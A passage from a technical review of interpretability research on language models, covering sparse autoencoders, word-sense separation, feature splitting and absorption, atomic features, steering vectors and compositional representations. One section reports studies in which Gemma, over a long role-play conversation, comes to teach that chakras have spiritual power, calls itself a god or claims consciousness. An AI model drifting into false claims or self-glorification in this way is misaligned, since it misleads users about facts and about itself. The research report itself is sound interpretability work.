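They conclude that SAEs fail to separate word form from meaning. But this count would also include the toy autoencoder's latent for the word "bank" from the first section, which had an activation of 1.9 in both sentences. A latent for a word should respond to all the word's senses, and the toy autoencoder still separated the two senses of "bank" with its river and money latents. The count therefore shows how much of an SAE's description of a word is independent of its sense, not how often the SAE confuses two concepts.

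One of their examples, latent 5132 in a GPT-2 dictionary, may not even represent word form. It responds equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", but it is active on almost half of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word and probably represents something much more general.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a benchmark that directly tests whether latents separate word senses. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, and half the pairs use the word in the same sense while the other half use it in different senses. An SAE succeeds on a pair if its most active latent at the word is the same in both sentences when the senses match and different when they don't. In GPT-2 Small, "space" in a sentence about astronauts activated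 a latent that promotes "flight" and "gravity", while "space" in a sentence about the gap between someone's teeth activated one that promotes "occupied" and "vacated".

The toy autoencoder fails by this standard because "bank" is its most active latent in both sentences. PS-Eval therefore tests whether the sense dominates an SAE's description of a word, not only whether it appears there. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may not represent the word's meaning.

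An SAE can get better at reconstruction without doing better on this test. Suppose the vectors for the two senses are (4, 1) and (4, −1). A single latent with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct both as (4, 0), with a squared error of 1 out of a squared length of 17, or 6%. An SAE can therefore reach a low error without distinguishing the senses, and can lower it further by describing something else better. Minegishi and colleagues combined precision and recall on PS-Eval into one score. TopK and JumpReLU, two activation functions designed to improve the balance between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, scored worse than plain ReLU. Larger dictionaries did improve accuracy on the test, but only until they had about 64 times as many latents as the vector had entries.

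Different senses activated different latents more often from about the sixth layer on, even though reconstruction got worse with depth. Attention outputs also did better on this measure than feed-forward outputs or the running vector. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help to separate senses, which is plausible because attention brings in the context. But an SAE that activates latents at random gets the best score on it, because two random choices almost never agree. SAEs trained on attention outputs had a lower combined score, so some of their apparent success may come from latents that vary even when the meaning stays the same.

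### Four occurrences of "bank"

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, followed one word through GPT-2 Small with independent component analysis, an older method that needs no large dictionary. It looks for directions along which the values are far from a bell curve, for example near zero for most tokens and large for a few. The researchers then labelled the directions by hand. Their test paragraph contains "bank" four times:

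- "Maya stopped at the bank" (to deposit a check)
- "sitting on the grassy bank" (of a river)
- "first a bank" (with counters and vaults)
- "then a bank" (of earth beside the river)

In the static embedding, all four have the same components, including "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". The static vector therefore mixes meaning with spelling, and its most prominent meaning is financial.

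The mixtures then diverge. For the grassy bank, the five strongest components include "Water" and "Place, Location" at layer 8, and "Crouch, Sit" and "Body Movement" by layer 10. Parts of the original mixture persist for a while. "Letter B" is still among the five strongest at layer 6, and "Financial" is among them at layers 6 and 8, although this bank is the edge of a river. By layer 10, neither is in the top five.

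The last "bank" looks financial through most of the network, which is reasonable because the model has processed "counters, accounts, and vaults" by then but not "of earth".

Liu and Han found no single direction that separates financial banks from river banks. The "Financial" component seems to track a topic rather than one sense of "bank", since in another sentence it is active at "bank" but also near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A holist would expect this, because on that view each use of a word draws on whatever the context makes relevant. The evidence comes from only one paragraph, though, and the method returns at most as many directions as the vector has entries, so it could have missed a direction for river banks.

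### The independence assumption in sparse autoencoders

All these methods assign each feature a fixed direction, and researchers usually assume that it means the same thing throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examine a related assumption, that features at different tokens are independent. An SAE's training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token. If one reads the objective as a statement about probabilities, that sum becomes a product:

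$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ contains the activations of all latents at token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ is the sparsity penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Because each factor involves only one token, a river latent is no more likely to be active at a token that follows twenty others about rivers. The formula also implies that the number of active latents is about the same at the start of a text as after 500 tokens.

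Lubana and colleagues found that language model vectors are non-stationary, in that they vary in more and more dimensions as a text goes on and the correlation between neighbouring vectors depends on their position. The preceding 500 vectors accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the next one.

These findings do not show that features change their meaning. A river latent could keep one direction and one meaning throughout a chapter while being active for long stretches. The independence assumption is only a preference built into training, so an SAE can still activate the same latent at a hundred tokens in a row.

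Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis. It divides each vector into a part that an attention step can predict from earlier tokens and a novel part, which a sparse autoencoder describes. In a story about a river, the setting should be mostly in the predictable part and the arrival of the word "bank" in the novel part.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed vectors about as well as standard SAEs. When the researchers grouped the tokens of a story by similarity, the groups based on the predictable parts followed the events of the plot, while those based on standard SAE codes mostly put identical words together, such as the occurrences of "and". In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part reflected the correct reading, while the SAE codes reflected the misleading one. Standard SAEs evidently favour what is new at each token, which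 may be one reason so many of their latents respond to a word in all its senses.

The new method still assumes that the novel parts are independent of one another. It also worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, where the predictable part no longer dominated. There is little direct evidence that the model uses the predictable part. In one task, the model had to infer a map of nine linked words from a long sequence, and replacing the predictable part changed its predictions as expected for only four of the nine words.

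### Concept directions in different contexts

Steering can test more directly whether a concept has a constant direction. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the running vector to make a behaviour more likely, such as turning every topic towards cooking. They usually compute it by averaging the differences between vectors from texts that show the behaviour and vectors from texts that don't. If the concept had one constant direction, the differences from all contexts would point the same way.

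In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a concept's direction changes from question to question, for 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposed instructions with 100 questions and took the difference between the model's representations under the two instructions in each pair. Concept granularity is the average cosine between differences for the same question, divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. If the same-question average is 0.8 and the overall average is 0.4, the granularity is 2. In that case, the instruction pairs give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes between questions.

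Concepts with higher granularity were harder to steer. The correlation between granularity and the best result was −0.46, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction still often exists, and that earlier attempts failed partly because the layer or strength was poorly chosen.

Steering vectors can point in different directions and still have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors made from the same data using seven different prompt templates. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. This could happen if the vectors share a component, as two vectors for the same word can even when their cosine similarity is low, and only that component drives the behaviour. The paper favours another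 explanation, that each template yields a different linear approximation of a behaviour that no single direction represents exactly.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that the parts of a model that represent a concept most consistently can differ from the parts that most affect its answers. They studied relations such as "antonym" in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with examples in three formats: English word pairs, pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They built function vectors from the attention heads that contributed most to the right answer, and concept vectors from the heads whose outputs for the same concept were most similar across formats. Each type of vector used five heads, and the two sets did not overlap in any of the four models.

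Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added an "antonym" vector, with the gain in percentage points.

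| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | the start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Concept vectors unsurprisingly look alike across formats, since Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for that property. Their consistent effect on the output is better evidence, because it played no part in the choice. These models therefore have something close to a constant representation of "antonym". But concept vectors generally steered the output less strongly than function vectors in a matching format, and had almost no effect on prompts without examples. In this respect they differ from a classical symbol, which would both stay constant and drive the behaviour.

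### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more drastic change in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B's vectors to separate factual from non-factual answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". When the user said it was "opposite day" and the model began to give false answers, the classifier's output reversed, and it labeled false answers as factual.

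The direction might have represented only the answer the model was about to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that separated true from false answers in both ordinary and opposite-day examples. They then replayed a conversation in which the model comes to claim consciousness, and another in which it teaches that chakras have spiritual power and eventually calls itself a god. The direction stayed roughly stable for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part.

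The direction may have kept a fairly constant meaning throughout, and "factual" may be the wrong label for it. It may instead represent something like what is true according to the character the model is playing. On opposite day the character knows the truth and states the reverse, whereas in the chakra conversation the character believes the claims. This reading also fits an experiment in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representation flipped back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation, but they tested few conversations and did not show that the model uses this direction to choose its answers.

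### Steering and editing shared features

Steering or editing a feature that several senses share changes all of them. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed sense-blind neurons for the word "match" from one layer of GPT-2, predictions got worse almost equally for both senses. Removing sense-selective neurons was 5.5 times as specific for "match" and 12 times as specific for "light".

They also tried ROME, which changes an association stored in a model by rewriting part of a feed-forward network. They aimed to change a prediction for one sense of a word without affecting the other. Shielding the sense-blind neurons from the edit raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The gain was statistically reliable but tiny, so shielding these neurons is far from enough to isolate one sense.

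Context can also change what an intervention does. Lampinen and colleagues found that intervening along one direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras with no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made "no" more likely. Its effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another. Anyone who edits what a model predicts about river banks should also check its predictions about savings banks, and repeat both checks late in several different conversations.

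## Whether the features found by sparse autoencoders are indivisible

An SAE's latents may have meaningful parts, so they need not be atoms in Fodor's sense. They would be good candidates if the same latents appeared in dictionaries of every size and none broke down into others. But latents often change with dictionary size, and many look like mixtures.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

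A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple case in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where an SAE had one latent for tokens starting with "L" and another for tokens starting with "l". Splits like this do little harm to interpretation, because both latents are easy to identify, but they leave it unclear whether the broad feature or the narrower ones are the basic units.

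Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma SAE, one latent was active at most tokens starting with S but inactive at "short". A second latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

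Chanin and colleagues then had the model name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" latent affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. When they removed only the latent's S component first, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" latent therefore has at least one meaningful part, and the model's spelling depends on that part.

Absorption seems to come from the way SAEs learn. Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny SAE on artificial vectors made from four perpendicular features, and it recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE merged the two directions into one latent, and the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present.

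Composition is the same kind of merger between features that don't depend on each other. The standard example is a blue square. Suppose a network represents two colours and three shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and represents a blue square as the sum of the blue and square directions. An SAE can rebuild the sum in two ways:

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active at once | Total activation |
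|---|---|---|---|
| two colours and three shapes | 5 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| every coloured shape | 6 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Simple latents and compounds both rebuild the vector exactly, but the sparsity penalty favours the compounds, just as it favoured a single direction for "river bank". TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of latents active, also favour compounds, because a compound uses one active latent instead of two. However, compounds require a larger dictionary. Three colours and three shapes take six simple latents or nine compounds, while a hundred of each take 200 or 10,000. Compounds are therefore most advantageous when a dictionary has spare latents.

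Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove a general version of this for a parent feature of strength $z_p$ and a more specific child of strength $z_c$. Separate latents have a total activation of $z_p + z_c$, while a merged latent needs only

$$\sqrt{z_p^2 + z_c^2} < z_p + z_c$$

The proof compares dictionaries that reconstruct the vectors equally well. But a merged latent has one fixed direction, so it can reconstruct every input exactly only if parent and child always occur in the same proportion. If their strengths are 1 and 1 in one input and 1 and 2 in another, no single direction fits both inputs.

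### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

The first method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If inserting a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked and is called novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the inserted latent duplicates it. This kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it replaces its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

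Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were sorted by direction. In GPT-2, a latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller SAE was evidently missing something, not just representing it more coarsely.

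Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a blue-square latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To look for such mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them per direction. Many of the results are easy to interpret:

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
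|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with capital E |
| rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing their directions with the nearest ones from the ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs contain directions that smaller SAEs also learn.

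It is weaker evidence that the latents contain only those directions. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' own directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so one good clue, such as "astronomy", would often be enough to pick the right one.

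The sample covers only two fairly small models and no very large SAEs. The number of active latents may matter more than these limits. The dictionary grew 128-fold from the smallest GPT-2 SAE to the largest, but the average number of latents active at once rose only from 35 to 44. The larger SAEs therefore had many spare latents but were under almost the same sparsity pressure, and compound latents are most useful under those conditions.

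### Training methods that discourage compounds

If the sparsity penalty causes these mergers, a different training method might prevent them. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents to each rebuild the vector on their own. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the groups were the first 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the latents, and the full set. The smallest group has too few latents to cover narrow topics, so training favours keeping general ones there. Another method, OrtSAE, penalises latents for having similar directions.

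Jin and colleagues' own method penalises inconsistent use of similar latents across a batch of inputs. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, it squares each latent's activations, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two square roots. Suppose a parent feature occurs in 25 inputs and its child in five of those, always at strength 1.

| Latents | Total activation | Sum of the two square roots |
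|---|---|---|
| separate parent and child | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 |
| parent absorbed by the child's latent | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

Unlike the usual penalty, which favours absorption, the new one favours separate latents. The method multiplies the new penalty by the squared cosine between the two latents' directions, so it is zero for perpendicular latents.

Penalizing latents for having similar directions reduced splitting and absorption in SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both even more, but reconstructed the vectors less accurately. The amount of splitting and absorption therefore depends heavily on the training method. The new latents may not be closer to the model's own features, though, because the penalty pushes latents apart whether or not the model's features are perpendicular. Jin and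 colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress real features whose directions are similar.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that unstable latents are compatible with a fixed set of atomic features. They start from a postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis with $M$ feature directions, at most $K$ features active in any input and no negative strengths. If $A$ is the matrix of directions, there must also be a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

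$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$$

for every list of strengths $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This ensures that two different descriptions never give the same vector. Their difference has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so $A$ can't turn it into zero.

Their first theorem is that this dictionary is the only efficient one, provided that features occur in every combination of $K$ and that their strengths vary freely. Any other dictionary that describes all the vectors exactly with at most $K$ features per input must have more than $M$ features and also need all $K$. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features can be exact only if it uses at least $2K$ of them for some input.

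They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. The word is handy until the person needs to describe a tree without a sidewalk. That takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

Real SAEs are neither exact nor large enough to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, the recovery principle. It says that an SAE of limited size, trained with suitable sparsity, approximately recovers the most common atoms in its data. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents is sure to recover atom $i$ if

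$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms qualify.

The proof works with groups of atoms before single ones. Suppose "blue" and "square" often occur together at varying strengths, so that their combined vectors fill part of a plane. An SAE with a low overall error must reconstruct most of these vectors well. The condition on $A$, which the SAE's directions must also meet, prevents the best description from changing much between nearby vectors. So even if the SAE uses different latents for different parts of the plane, a single pair must reconstruct the vectors within a small enough region, and that pair must span almost the same plane as "blue" and "square". The same reasoning gives a pair of latents for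 the plane of "blue" and "large". The two planes meet in one line, the direction of "blue", so the latent that the pairs share must point almost exactly along it.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 16 times as large only quadruples that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

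### Tests on dictionaries of different sizes

The recovery principle predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on about 90 million texts and two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and raised the number active at once from 32 to 128. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

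| Latents in the SAE | Found in all larger SAEs, Gemini | Found in all larger SAEs, Nemotron | Found in a second SAE of the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the latents in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents simply keep splitting as SAEs grow. The result is weaker at other sizes. At 32,768, even a second SAE of the same size, trained from a different random starting point, reproduced only 54% of the latents. This is compatible with the recovery principle, since rare atoms should be the least stable, and the latents that reappeared did tend to be more common.

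The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents for whatever the texts have in common. In SAEs with 16,384 latents, 26 to 59% of directions matched across datasets, for instance between Wikipedia and other texts, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular to one another, and a change in the data can rotate many of them at once.

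Large SAEs should also recover parent and child features together. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the SAE whose best single latent identified the category most accurately was one of the two largest. They also found 114,762 parent–child pairs of latents in the largest Gemini SAE, some of which form chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns".

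### Molecules and the number of active latents

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by describing some latents as molecules, meaning combinations of atoms. Suppose there are atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent for this family learns a blend of all three that is active for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so a general "pet" latent is again active for all pets.

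The Gemini SAEs followed this pattern for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on words with each two-letter beginning.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048, separate latents had taken over most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each combined the direction for its own two letters with some of the direction for "a".

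Molecules can also mix the meanings of an ambiguous word. One latent in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. It even responds to a question about Autobots that doesn't contain the word. The largest SAE has separate latents for these topics, so some latents in smaller SAEs may blend word senses because those SAEs have too few latents to separate them.

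The dip at medium sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, 128. When few latents can be active at once, describing a dog with one "pet plus dog" latent lets the SAE use another latent for something else in the text. An SAE allowed enough active latents gains little from the merger and can keep "pet" separate. If this explanation is right, much of the reported splitting comes from allowing too few active latents. That could also explain Leask and colleagues' compounds, since their large GPT-2 SAEs used hardly more latents at once than their small ones.

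More active latents are not always better, however. When Peng and colleagues used 128 active latents instead of 32 in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096, the share of its latents found in all larger SAEs fell from 73% to 59%. According to the theory, there is a correct number, but nobody knows what it is for a real model.

The evidence for molecules is also partly circular. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and describe smaller SAEs in terms of them. This makes the largest SAE's latents atoms by definition, although an SAE ten times as large might break them down further.

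### What the uniqueness proof assumes

The first theorem doesn't apply to the blue square, because the example breaks its conditions. Blue and square always have strength 1, and no shape is both red and blue. Without contradicting the theorem, six compounds can therefore describe every coloured shape exactly with one active latent, while the five simple features need two. If an image had blueness of strength 2 and squareness of strength 1, a latent that combines them equally could not rebuild the vector on its own.

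The dispute between the two groups therefore depends partly on whether a model's features vary in strength independently. Topic features plausibly do, since a text can be mostly about tennis and slightly about England. Spelling features are less likely to, because a word either starts with S or doesn't, so one would expect absorption to be easy to find in spelling, as it was.

The first theorem also requires every combination of features to occur, which rules out hierarchies, since any text about hash browns is also about food. The recovery principle is less strict, but for any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other. If two features always appear together in the data, no method can separate them, and they count as one atom in the theory. An atom in this sense may still have meaningful parts, as long as those parts never appear separately in the data.

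Peng and colleagues prove a third theorem for families of one parent and two children, but it guarantees only which inputs activate each latent. The directions are not unique. Let jazz be (1, 0) and whatever is specific to John Coltrane (0, 1), so that a text with both at strength 1 has the vector (1, 1). At least three pairs of latents rebuild it:

| Jazz direction | Coltrane direction | Jazz activation | Coltrane activation |
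|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows absorption, which Peng and colleagues exclude by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. For the vector (1, 2), the jazz activation in that row would have to be −1, which the postulate rules out. Nothing excludes the second row, where each latent is active for the same texts as in the first row.

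"Scientist" could be part of the Einstein latent's direction, or it could be a separate latent that is active whenever Einstein comes up. Both descriptions can fit the same vectors, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show whether the Einstein concept contains "scientist" or only occurs with it.

The tests also don't establish whether the theory holds for words. Both models represent whole texts and were trained to compare them, not to predict the next token. A stable "Food" latent in such a model shows that food is a stable topic of texts, but not that "bread" has an indivisible representation in GPT-2 or Gemma. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream of a language model.

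### When two latents count as the same feature

All the figures for shared latents depend on what counts as a match. A cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous, because a latent that combines "pet" and "dog" equally has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each and so could count as the same feature as "pet". Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, so their division into novel and reconstruction latents does not mean quite the same thing in the two models.

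Peng and colleagues checked their results in two other ways. First, they counted a match only if neither latent had another partner above the limit, which rules out a "pet" latent that resembles both "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". The share of directions that matched across datasets hardly changed, at 25 to 57%. Second, they compared activations, counting two latents as the same if their activations across all the texts had a correlation of at least 0.7. By this measure, 60% of the latents in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 reappeared in all larger ones, compared with 73% by direction.

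Activations are a better standard than directions for comparing latents in hierarchies, since the Coltrane latent can have different directions while responding to the same texts. Only activations can be compared across models, because each model's vectors belong to a different space. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs had about 11,000 latents in common at a correlation of 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary, and 27,000 at 0.5. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. But two latents with matching activations could still be the same compound, so agreement between SAEs is evidence that a feature is stable, not that it is indivisible.

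### Fidelity and stability

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two measures of how close a set of units comes to being atomic. Fidelity is the share of the variance in a model's vectors that the units can rebuild. Stability measures whether the units overlap little enough to be told apart. A classical result says that a sum of at most $K$ units has only one such description if no two units overlap by more than a certain amount:

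$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two units. With 20 active units, it has to stay below 1/39, or about 0.026. A few extreme cases would make any real dictionary fail this condition, so stability is the largest share of inputs and of pairs of units for which the condition holds. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with a modified cosine that accounts for the shape of the whole dictionary.

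In an earlier paper, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), neurons had perfect fidelity but a stability of only 0.5%. The 2026 paper compares several types of SAE, including Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models, and a new design called BiJumpReLU. A BiJumpReLU latent is active when its value is either above a positive threshold or below a negative one, and training sets both thresholds. These are the average results for Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text:

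| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 72% | 68% |
| ReLU | 75% | 86% |
| TopK, 50 active | 89% | 39% |
| JumpReLU | 95% | 98% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU ranked first on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and the models included two image generators. Gemma Scope was at a disadvantage because the other SAEs were trained on the same kind of data used in the test.

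Stability depends heavily on how many latents are active. Random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, the size of Gemma 2 2B's vectors, would have a stability of about 37% with 50 latents active and 78% with 20. The TopK SAEs scored 39% and 85%, respectively. Much of the difference between types of SAE may therefore reflect how few latents each uses at once rather than how well each has found the model's features.

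A dictionary could get perfect scores by memorising its data. If every input had its own latent, the reconstruction would be exact with only one latent active, so $K$ would be 1 and any two different directions would meet the condition. This is a real concern here because the BiJumpReLU SAEs had about 221,000 latents for 300,000 Wikipedia vectors per layer. Hu and colleagues' earlier paper found that SAEs identified atoms reliably only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. That would be expected if the dictionaries were memorising, but also if models have a very large number of rare features, as Peng and colleagues assume.

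Hu and colleagues also found that more stable SAEs had latents with clearer meanings (rank correlation 0.71). They took up to ten inputs that activated a latent and rated the latent by how many of them had something in common. A latent that responds only to a few nearly identical inputs would get a high rating, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation either.

### Units of meaning in HowNet

The most direct comparison with human concepts in this work uses HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe words with about 2,500 basic units of meaning called sememes. Hu and colleagues trained BiJumpReLU SAEs on every layer of three models, using HowNet's 123,000 English entries. For each of 2,135 sememes, they looked for the atom whose active entries best matched the entries described with that sememe, and then for the best combination of atoms from any layer.

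Only about 1% of sememes matched a single atom almost completely, and most needed more than six. The average was between 54 and 62, depending on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single atom covered 23% of a sememe's entries on average, while the best combination covered 99%. The share of covered entries that really belonged to the sememe stayed at 69%. Some individual results for this model were:

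| Sememe | Entries in HowNet | Atoms in the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| MALAWI | 8 | 2 |
| MORNING | 113 | 40 |
| BACTERIA | 371 | 109 |
| DISTRICT | 1,076 | 49 |

The atoms for MALAWI wrongly included only one entry, "Kwacha", the country's currency, and its omission under MALAWI is arguably a gap in HowNet. The atoms for MORNING covered all 113 entries but also included "lunch", "sunset" and "night job".

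Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Their SAEs had 143,000 to 147,000 latents per layer, more than the number of entries, so narrow atoms were likely from the start. The search also covered up to 3.8 million atoms across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, which makes it easier to find a good match by chance. Running the same search on random groups of entries would show how much easier.

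The combinations also differ in kind from the blue square, where both features are active at once because the image is both blue and square. The 40 atoms for MORNING mostly split its entries, with about three entries per atom, much as latents for potatoes and cheese divide up the topic of food. That makes MORNING a broad category, but it does not show that the concept has 40 parts. HowNet describes many words with several sememes at once, and these words would allow a better test. If the concepts behind them are composed of parts, a single entry should activate a separate atom for each of its sememes.

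## Whether representations of words combine systematically

Systematic combination requires general rules for putting the parts of a model's representations together, whatever those parts are. A model's behaviour is systematic if the model handles new combinations of familiar words correctly. Its representations are systematic if one general function computes the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts.

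A model that behaves systematically may not have systematic representations, because it can get the right answer in other ways. Suppose a model has never seen the phrase "fake trumpet" but answers correctly that a fake trumpet is not a trumpet. It may have a general rule for "fake", or it may answer by analogy with a similar phrase it has seen, such as "fake violin". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) presents evidence for analogy over rules in a related task, in which the language model GPT-J turned invented adjectives into nouns, as "sensitive" becomes "sensitivity". A transformer could also use the vectors at "fake" and "trumpet" separately, without forming a vector for the phrase.

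The opposite gap is possible too. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the answers of twelve models with their internal states on three tests:

| Test | Valid inference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| AddOne | set a new record → set a record | arrested the alleged thief → arrested the thief |
| PLANE | red car → red vehicle | small elephant → small animal |
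| CompComb | trenchcoat → coat | turncoat → coat |

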